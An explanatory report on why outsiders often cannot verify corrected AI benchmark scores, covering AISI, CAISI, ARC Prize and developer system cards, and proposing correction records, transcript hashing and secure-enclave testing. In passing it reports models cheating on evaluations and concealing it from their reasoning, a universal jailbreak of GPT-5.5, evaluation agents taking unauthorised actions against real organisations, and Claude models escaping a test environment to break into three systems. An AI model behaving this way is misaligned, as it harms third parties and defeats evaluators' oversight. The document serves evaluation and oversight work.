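Two tests of the same ability can give very different scores even if neither contains a mistake. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the model passed 14 of the company's 15 simulated network attacks (93%) but completed AISI's simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI's simulation has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI also counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so 1 success in 10 would count as a pass under its rule.

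### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) used all of these approaches in one evaluation, published on 1 May. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To rule out a configuration error, it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. CAISI reports a score of 90% for the model on that benchmark.

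That comes close to a matched rerun, and it supports DeepSeek's figure. But with 198 questions and a score of 90%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a fault that lowered the score by a point or so could go unnoticed. GPQA-Diamond also tests only question answering, so a match suggests that CAISI had installed the model properly but is little evidence of whether CAISI's agent harness suited it.

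CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified under its own settings, using a simple agent built into Inspect and a budget of 500,000 tokens, weighted by CAISI's own formula. V4 Pro scored 74%. In a footnote, CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', likely because of the system prompt, the harness and the token budget.

The gap can be large. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI reported a score of 63.0% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's own score would be at least 71.5% even if every task it left out counted as a failure, so the omitted tasks leave more than 8 points of the gap unexplained. CAISI's explanation, that the set-ups differ, is plausible, but confirming it would require running the same model under both set-ups.

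The rest of CAISI's suite included tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. V4 Pro was within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond. But it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, and 46% to Opus's 63% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

CAISI combines the results by giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and modeling the chance of success as σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

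On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI, an American agency, placed it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, so it could not have picked tests after seeing which ones made the Chinese model look weak, though the suite could still favour some models by design.

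AISI's tests gave different gaps again. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on short hacking tasks. On the 32-step network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and not among the leading models for hacking. These results matter to anyone estimating how long defenders have to prepare, but they don't show that any score in DeepSeek's report is wrong. The GPQA-Diamond check directly tested one of those scores.

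### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of its two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference in points | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
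|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's preferred harness with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. According to TNW, a harness built by Nvidia also improved Claude Opus 5's result on the same test, from 30.2% to clearing every level.

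The table shows that ARC Prize measured the 98.6% in OpenAI's embargoed draft at maximum effort and the 99.9% in its live post at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched settings between the two. If so, neither figure is a mistake. The difference between them may not be meaningful, because ARC Prize gives no margin of error and five of the six Provider Adapter scores are within two points of each other.

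OpenAI and the foundation both report 99.9%, but OpenAI was probably quoting the foundation's result, because the official games are not public. If so, the score was measured only once, and the match does not independently confirm it. A second measurement would be expensive, since the two headline runs together cost about $45,000 and all twelve runs cost about $358,500.

OpenAI had disputed the standard harness before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

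OpenAI argued that its settings were closer to how people use the model in its products. ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface makes comparisons between companies fair, and that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern what the test should measure. The 13.3% was correct under the test's rules, so the 38.3% is a separate result under new settings, not a correction. ARC Prize now promises to report results from both harnesses with clear labels, though it doesn't say whether OpenAI's complaint influenced this decision.

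Outside testing is less help with Astra's hallucination rate, which OpenAI changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis found in its own knowledge test that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51%. That is a 1.8-fold drop, compared with 2.9-fold in OpenAI's restored figures and 4.7-fold in the temporary ones. Both companies' tests show that Astra improved, but they probably measure different kinds of false statement, so Artificial Analysis's result can't show which of OpenAI's figures was right.

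Evaluators also sometimes publish inconsistent scores. TNW noticed that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, gave Astra's standard-harness score as 66% in a post, while the foundation's table lists 62.7%. TNW treats the table as authoritative. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### Changes in AISI's own figures

AISI's results for two models changed several times between April and May 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step network, in 3 of 10 attempts and succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks. OpenAI's system card then gave AISI's first figures for GPT-5.5.

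AISI published its own post on GPT-5.5 on 30 April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder both report from it that GPT-5.5 completed the network in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds the expert-task rates for both models. The last set of figures comes from a May post on trends, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

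| Where the figures appeared | GPT-5.5, network | Mythos Preview, network | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos Preview, expert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's post on Mythos Preview | — | 3 of 10 | — | 73% |
| OpenAI's system card | 1 of 10 | — | 66.7% | — |
| AISI's post on GPT-5.5, as reported in the press | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| AISI's post on trends | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | — | — |

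AISI says Mythos Preview's result rose from 3 to 6 because it had received a newer checkpoint. That checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI adds that later versions of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimates, so the earlier checkpoint's 3 of 10 on the first network is still a true result for that checkpoint.

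In the same post, AISI doesn't mention GPT-5.5's earlier 2 of 10 or explain the third success. It may have run ten new attempts, tested another checkpoint or rescored an old attempt.

The expert-task rates are more puzzling. The percentages and margins of error in OpenAI's card are consistent with a set of 21 expert tasks. AISI averages five attempts at each task, which would make 105 attempts per model. If so, GPT-5.5 rose from 70 successes to 75, and Mythos Preview fell from 77 to 72. Each change is as large as if a single task had switched between failing all five attempts and passing all five.

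That could be a coincidence. A repaired task could explain one of the changes but is less likely to explain both, because one model's score rose and the other's fell. A stricter review for cheating could explain the fall for Mythos Preview, but not the rise for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch reports the 68.6% without mentioning the earlier 73%.

The changes put GPT-5.5 about 3 points ahead of Mythos Preview, which had led by about 6 points on the earlier figures. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos on a range of these short tasks. The margin of error on GPT-5.5's first score was 16 points either way, so neither lead was good evidence of a real difference.

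The older figures remain online. A copy of AISI's Mythos Preview post saved on 21 July still gives 73% and 3 of 10, which preserves the record, but it has no note directing readers to the newer results. A copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card saved on 31 May still gives 1 of 10, although AISI had already published both higher figures. OpenAI accurately reported AISI's pre-release test, but anyone who relied on the card alone would have underestimated what AISI later measured.

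### "Updated" dates at CAISI

CAISI puts release and update dates at the bottom of its evaluation pages but doesn't describe the updates. It updated the DeepSeek V4 Pro page one day after release and the Kimi K2 Thinking page four weeks after. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July and was updated on 12 August.

An overnight edit may only have fixed a typo. The Kimi K3 update came almost three weeks later, after the date the developer had promised to release the model's weights. The updated page still describes that release as upcoming, so the institutes evidently didn't revise everything. They may have changed a score or only a chart label, and a reader would need an earlier copy to find out.

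In this evaluation, the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from a single 41-task test, on which the model scored 32%. Grading one task differently could change that score by up to 2.4 percentage points.

CAISI handles changes between reports better. On the Kimi K2 Thinking page, it warns that its censorship scores are not directly comparable with those in an earlier report because it had expanded its question set. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro table, it notes that it averages ARC-AGI-2 results differently from the test's owner. With a similar note beside each update date, readers would know whether any scores had changed.

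### What ten attempts can establish

Some of the changes in AISI's network results may be due to chance. The older Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. If the two were equally capable, chance alone would divide their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. This is a p-value of 0.37 on a two-sided Fisher test, and statisticians usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to meet that threshold, since 8 would have given a p-value of 0.07.

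The network results alone can't separate the checkpoints, but the test doesn't show that they are equal. The newer one completed Cooling Tower, which is further evidence that it is stronger, so AISI's explanation is still reasonable.

For GPT-5.5, the change from 1 success to 3 has a p-value of 0.58. If AISI made three separate sets of ten attempts with the same checkpoint and settings, the best estimate of the success rate is the combined 6 in 30, or 20%. If the checkpoint or settings changed, the sets shouldn't be combined, so readers need AISI to say whether they did.

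An evaluator needs about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. AISI puts the cost of a full-length attempt at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 42 would cost about $3,600. Newer models may cost more, but the computing bill alone doesn't explain why an institute stops at ten attempts. Staff time and temporary access also limit how much it can do.

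Evaluators can also get more information from each attempt by counting partial progress. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses saved attempts at the same network and gives credit for each of nine milestones. A model that stops just before the end therefore scores higher than one that fails near the start, although a count of completed attacks would treat both as failures. AISI says on its blog that it has released optstop, a program that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise.

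### Corrections too small for a rerun

A score varies less on a larger test, but many corrections are smaller than the variation that remains. Anthropic corrected its multi-agent BrowseComp score by 0.24 points, when the standard error was about 1 point. However, that standard error is calculated as if the questions were independent draws from a larger pool.

A matched rerun uses the same questions, so the score varies only because the model answers inconsistently. If the model always solves 1,000 of the questions, never solves 74, and solves each of the other 192 half the time, it averages 1,096 right answers (86.6%), with a standard deviation of about 7 answers (0.55 points). Two such runs typically differ by about 10 answers, which is more than the three that Anthropic's correction removed.

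Averaging many reruns would give a precise estimate of the model's usual score, but it wouldn't confirm the correction. The correction depends on eleven flagged answers in one run, and an outsider can check those only by reading the transcripts of the original answers and their replacements.

CAISI researchers read transcripts for 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found two on which OpenAI's o3 had looked up a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix, according to NIST. Marking both wrong would lower the score by at most 0.4 points. The standard error is about 2 points, so an ordinary rerun would not reveal a correction that small.

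A rerun can reproduce the original mistake. If the outsider's set-up also lets the model reach the newer code, the model may copy it again and get a similarly inflated score. Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts even when the scores match. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability results, and that to its knowledge none of these results includes a successful cheat. AISI also uses a language model to look for cheating, but warns that this model may miss some cases.

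Reruns are more useful for checking larger corrections. Anthropic corrected Opus 4's cheating rate from 5% to 19%, a difference that would show up in a rerun of as few as 100 tasks, where the standard error is at most 4 percentage points. An outsider would still need the tasks and prompt Anthropic used.

CAISI, ARC Prize and AISI ran the tests described above to assess new models, not to check corrected scores. AISI did try to check one of OpenAI's fixes, but it was to a safeguard rather than a score. According to Digital Watch, AISI found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

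## Access limits that stop outsiders from confirming a correction

AISI couldn't confirm that OpenAI's safeguard fix worked, even though it had far more access to GPT-5.5 than most outsiders get. Other evaluators may lack the right model, the test questions, a reliable connection or permission to publish. Most of these limits exist for good reasons, but each means that outsiders have to take some corrections on trust.

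### Models that customers can't buy or can no longer run

A matched rerun requires the checkpoint that produced the original score. Customers usually request a model by its product name, but the company can change the checkpoint behind that name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked the errors of GPT models on a materials-science task over 18 months. In November 2024, one model's typical error shifted by nearly half a unit within a day, which the paper traces to an undocumented update. Anyone who reran a test that week could have wrongly blamed the original evaluator for the difference.

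OpenAI made model versions easier to tell apart with GPT-5.6. On 6 August 2026, it gave ChatGPT users new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, while its Codex and ChatGPT Work products kept the old ones. The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), labels the two sets "July" and "August", so readers can tell which version a score belongs to.

The month still doesn't identify the exact checkpoint. The card's hacking scores come from "near-final, representative checkpoints" of the August models. OpenAI says it added no training meant to improve hacking skills between those checkpoints and the launch versions, so the launch versions would probably score about the same. But if OpenAI later corrected one of these scores, an outsider could rerun the test only on the launch version. Reasoning effort causes the same problem. Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from an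 effort level that customers couldn't buy.

Evaluators often have to test an unfinished model, because the company needs the results before it decides whether to release it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a longer testing period can increase the difference between the tested model and the released one, since the model may change a good deal before launch.

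Outsiders can also lose access to commercially available models when companies retire them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for a specialised variant, or less if safety or compliance requires it. After the shutdown date, customers can no longer use the model through OpenAI's standard service.

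OpenAI's retirement date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 is 11 December 2026, according to a table quoted in the forum thread *Clarification needed*. Outsiders therefore had 16 months from launch to run GPT-5 on the 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had left out of its score. Private DevOps, which advises companies on the change, also lists the April 2025 version of o3 as affected. It adds that Microsoft's Azure cloud has a separate retirement calendar, so access there may end on a different date.

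GPT-5.6 Sol is also due to be retired. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records a notice of the retirement dated 23 November 2026, five months after METR published its three conflicting time horizons for the model. Once Sol is retired, outsiders won't be able to use new runs to resolve the conflict between those time horizons or the ExploitBench question.

Model retirement can prevent outsiders from rerunning many published results. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of those mentions, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. A third of the 172 papers citing Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it.

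*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight models it had tested were withdrawn a month later. One was Gemma 3 12B, which anyone with suitable hardware could still run because Google has published its weights. Developers have reasons to retire old models, which take up computing power and staff time and may have known safety problems. Once a closed model is retired, outsiders can still re-grade saved answers, but they can't check a correction that depends on new answers.

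### Tests that need the safeguards off

Public models often refuse to help with hacking or biological weapons. In a capability test, a refusal can look the same as a lack of skill, so evaluators try to remove the safeguards first. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they tested the American models with safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. Someone who reran the test on a public version and got a lower score wouldn't know whether the published score was wrong or the safeguards had interfered.

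OpenAI partly works around refusals in one of its biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. It reports the ordinary score and a second score that counts every refusal as a right answer. On the second score, both August models pass the 80% threshold that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. The second score is a cautious upper limit, but finding the true score would require a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

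Few organisations get models with reduced safeguards. AISI can switch off developers' hacking filters because it is a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI gave METR what METR calls a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI include models with reduced safeguards, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. Apollo Research (2026), which also tests models before release, notes that companies grant such early access voluntarily.

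OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers wider access, through two tiers for approved security professionals. In November 2026 OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and reproducing software flaws in authorised tests. But Daybreak is for defensive work, not for auditing scores, and a result from a specialised model wouldn't confirm one from Astra.

Developers have good reason not to offer this access to everyone who wants to check a score, because even a specialist government institute can lose control of a test that uses it. In July 2026 one such institute, AISI, ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused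 the code.

### Anthropic's halt and the new testing rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, five days before AISI discovered its own incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by the company's partner Irregular and broken into three organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access.

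Reuters reported at the end of August that external cyber evaluations of unreleased Claude models had resumed after a pause of "several weeks". Some outside testing of Anthropic's models continued during the pause, with AISI still running its agents on Claude Mythos 5, without the filters, from 25 to 28 July.

The pause is over, but Anthropic's new conditions could affect reruns for much longer. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these rules:

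- run the test without internet access by default;
- check that the model can't escape and that the task is solvable;
- state in every prompt what the model may and may not do;
- monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model breaks the rules.

These precautions make sense after what happened, and checking that tasks are solvable should prevent some faulty scores. But the precautions also change the test, so a lower score after August could come from the new rules. A model that used to complete a task by downloading a tool from the internet may now fail it, and a run that the monitor ends early may count as a failure. To confirm a correction to an older score, an evaluator might have to recreate conditions that Anthropic now discourages, though the company will consider internet access case by case.

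Outsiders could read the old transcripts instead of doing a new run, but Anthropic has withheld most transcripts of the three incidents to protect the organisations affected. It was arranging for METR to see all the transcripts and query the models.

### Hidden reasoning and discounted answers

Access to a model's reasoning matters most when a correction marks down answers obtained by cheating, because the final answer may not show whether the model broke the rules. For example, if a model submits a correct software fix, its reasoning may show that it remembered the fix from a later version of the program.

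In its July 2026 analysis of cheating in hacking tests, AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its figure on how models reason about cheating because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. AISI does quote the raw reasoning of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI also gave METR access to that reasoning.

Even with full access, outsiders can't settle every case. The models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much it writes before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the actions AISI classed as cheating. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Outsiders therefore need a record of the model's actions at least as much as they need its reasoning.

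AISI uses both in an automated monitor, which it checked against cheating that staff had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. AISI says no known cheating remains in its published results, but this depends on what the staff who read the transcripts could recognise. It warns that more capable models may hide cheating better, and that pressure to work quickly may leave evaluators too little time to check.

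A developer may withhold a model's raw reasoning because rivals could use it to train their own models. It may also withhold transcripts, which Charnock and colleagues note can contain dangerous details about pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. Redaction could remove some of these details, but it could also remove the passage that shows whether the model cheated.

### Private questions and who can see them

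Test owners keep questions private so that developers can't train models on the answers. This also prevents most people from checking a repaired question or answer key.

FrontierMath ranks models from several companies, including OpenAI, which owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned these problems and can see all of them, along with the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers.

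Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 problems in the easier tiers. Under these terms, a mathematician at a rival company who doubted one of the new answers couldn't look at the problem without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI could look at nearly all of the problems, so it could spot an error that lowered its own models' scores, while Anthropic and Google couldn't do the same for theirs. This doesn't mean OpenAI influenced the corrections.

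The arrangement also hasn't prevented disagreement about OpenAI's own scores. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath at high reasoning effort with a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11%. Epoch AI wasn't involved in OpenAI's tests of o3 or o3-mini, so it can only suggest that the harness, the computing power or the set of problems may explain the gap.

The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 32% on the older set of 180 problems would be about 58 right answers. If the newer set kept all of these problems except ten that moved to the public sample, at least 48 of those answers should still count. That would be 17% of the newer set's 290 problems, even if o3-mini solved none of the added ones. The remaining difference of about six points would have to come from the harness, the computing budget or chance, and an outsider would need OpenAI's set-up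 to find out which.

Developers' own private tests are even harder to check. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered 15 simulated network attacks, and the model passed 14 (93%). The August card for GPT-5.6 lists 13, of which GPT-5.5 passes 12 (92%). The score hardly changed, but outsiders can't examine the missing scenarios to see whether they were faulty. The August card also has no result for Sol on one scenario, so Sol's 83.3% is 10 passes out of 12. Counting that scenario would have made the score 77% if Sol failed it or 85% if Sol passed.

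### Failed connections and restricted hosting

An evaluator who has the questions also needs reliable access to the model. Epoch AI's Tier 4 score for Grok 4 was 2%, or one problem out of 48, but it would have been 19% if the model had also solved the eight problems hit by connection errors. Epoch AI sent those eight problems straight to scoring because the evaluation was urgent.

These failures can be temporary, as they were for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so waiting can solve the problem unless the developer retires the model first.

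Keeping test questions secure can mean using a less reliable service. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, for data security. On public tests, the model did as well there as on DeepSeek's own service, but Fireworks returned errors so often that Epoch AI scored only a sample of problems, which made the score less precise.

Hosting also limited the British and American institutes' tests of Kimi K3. They ran only selected cyber evaluations "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't describe. They may not have wanted to send private tasks to servers they didn't control. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on a single test, so it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

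That obstacle has since largely gone. TechInformed reports that the developer, Moonshot AI, has released the model's weights. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open models once the weights were released. Those models took 70 tests of specific hacking skills. Anyone with enough hardware can now run a copy of Kimi K3 that Moonshot can't update or retire.

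### Time and money

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected other examples with help from an AI model and checked some of them by hand:

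| Model | Outside evaluator | Documented testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Apollo Research also had early access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. METR's time-horizon evaluations take at least one to two weeks even without a correction. In three working days, an evaluator has little chance of finding a fault, getting it fixed and rerunning the test.

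Longer testing windows take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. Evaluators can keep testing after launch, but they may then face usage limits and safeguards that hide what the model can do. Some also have to wait for access. At first, only users approved by the White House could try GPT-5.6, according to thezvi in *GPT-5.6*.

Cost matters most for small corrections, which take many runs to confirm. Deeper access could reduce the number of runs. On a multiple-choice test, for example, an evaluator who can see the probability the model gives each answer doesn't have to estimate it from repeated runs. Companies often withhold these probabilities, partly because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and design.

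Some tests are too expensive for most outsiders to repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise for this. Outside experts therefore reviewed OpenAI's methods and results, and their comments led to changes.

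Developers sometimes pay for outside tests, which helps with costs but raises doubts about independence. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models and says payment never depends on the results. xAI paid Epoch AI for the Grok 4 evaluation and provided computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published an unflattering result of 2%.

### Permission to publish

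An evaluator may be able to check a correction but not be free to report the result. OpenAI's contract excerpts require outside testers to get its written approval before publishing research from pre-release work. The excerpts also classify unreleased models as confidential, including individual saved versions and all their outputs.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, evaluators can publish without OpenAI's approval if they independently test a model the company has already released. But if a disputed score came from a checkpoint that OpenAI never released, an evaluator who had tested that checkpoint would still need permission to publish the evidence. One of the excerpts lifts confidentiality after two years for information that isn't a trade secret, but by then few people may care about the score.

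METR worked under such terms when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and again with GPT-5.6 Sol. It says OpenAI's review of the Sol report did not change the report's conclusions or tone. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, which METR considers reasonable. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat its report as formal oversight.

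Governments can restrict publication too. Miller (2026) reports in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the US National Cyber Director told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, six weeks later, so either the order allowed exceptions or the report was wrong. CAISI may treat results for American models differently. Withholding details that would help an attacker is easier to justify than withholding a corrected percentage.

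### Who can still check a correction

| Limit | Correction that is hard to check | Who can still check it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested checkpoint or effort level isn't on sale | A new score from a pre-release model or an unsold setting | The developer, and outside testers with the same version |
| The developer has retired the model | Any correction that needs new answers | The developer, if it kept the model; anyone with saved answers can still re-grade them |
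| The test needs safeguards off | Corrected hacking and biology scores | AISI, CAISI, METR and other approved testers, for the models they can access |
| The model's reasoning is hidden | Answers marked wrong for cheating | The developer, and evaluators with full transcripts |
| The questions are private | Repaired questions and answer keys | The test's owner and operator; for FrontierMath, OpenAI and Epoch AI |
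| The service is unreliable or restricted | Answers marked wrong after failed connections | Anyone with the test once the service works, or with enough hardware if the weights are public |
| Time or money is short | Small changes that take many attempts to confirm | The developer, and well-funded evaluators after release |
| The developer or government controls publication | Disputed scores from confidential tests | The evaluator, who may need permission to report the result |

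## Records, technical proofs and legal powers that could widen checking

Outsiders could check many corrections without any new access to the model if developers published a full entry for each one and kept the transcripts behind it. Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 simulated break-ins, with four attempts at each, and reports that 84 of the 200 attempts succeeded. It later finds that its grader made mistakes. A minimum correction entry could look like this:

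| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old score | 42.0% (84 of 200 attempts), published 3 March |
| New score | 46.0% (92 of 200 attempts), published 20 April |
| Reason | The grader rejected stolen passwords that ended in a space, and accepted one that the model had read in a set-up file |
| Affected tasks | 12, 31 and 44 (nine failures became passes); 8 (one pass became a failure) |
| Procedure | Re-grading of all 200 saved answers, with no new runs |
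| Evaluation version | 2.3 before, 2.4 after |
| Checkpoint | Pre-release version of 14 February, high reasoning effort, for both scores |
| Checked by | An outside evaluator, who read the ten changed transcripts |

A reader can use the counts to confirm that 84 + 9 − 1 = 92. Readers also need the procedure, because a developer that rechecked only the failures would have reported 46.5%. None of these fields would help an attacker, since no one can infer a task's content from its number.

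A ninth field could list the conclusions that depend on the score, including any safety threshold the new score crosses and what the developer did about it.

### Saved transcripts and published hashes

An outsider with the 200 transcripts and both versions of the grader could repeat this correction without running the model. They could also read the ten transcripts whose grade changed and judge whether the new grades are right.

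The outsider would still have to trust that nobody had edited the transcripts. A cryptographic hash removes part of that worry. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the developer publishes the hash with its first score in March, an outsider who receives the files in April can recompute it, and a match shows that the files haven't changed since March. The hash should go in a public log that someone else runs, so that the developer can't change the date.

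Records of successful break-ins can help attackers, so the developer may want to release only the ten changed transcripts. It can build a Merkle tree by hashing each transcript separately, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publish only that final hash. To show that a transcript belongs to the set of 200, it gives the outsider that transcript and about eight other hashes, which are enough to recompute the final one. Each file should also contain a random string, or someone could guess a short answer and test the guess against its hash.

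A hash can't reveal runs that the developer never recorded. The developer could run the test five times and hash only the best run, or edit the transcripts before hashing them. The hash also doesn't show which model wrote the answers. Announcing the number of runs in advance and numbering each one in the public log would help, because the developer would have to explain any missing number. But the developer could still run the test privately before the announcement.

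### Running a test inside secure hardware

Old transcripts are of little use when a correction needs new answers, as when a badly worded question is repaired. Someone then has to run the model on the private questions, but the owner of the model and the owner of the questions may each be unwilling to hand theirs over. One option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the cloud company operating the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software inside the enclave. Each side can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check what will happen to its data before sending any.

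Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for a developer and an evaluator who don't want to share their secrets:

1. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special control.
2. Both sides request the attestation and compare it with the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and its own code.
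4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out.
5. When both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them.

They tried this with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set. Persuading a company to put a commercial model into an enclave was an advance on a 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic, which had involved only GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

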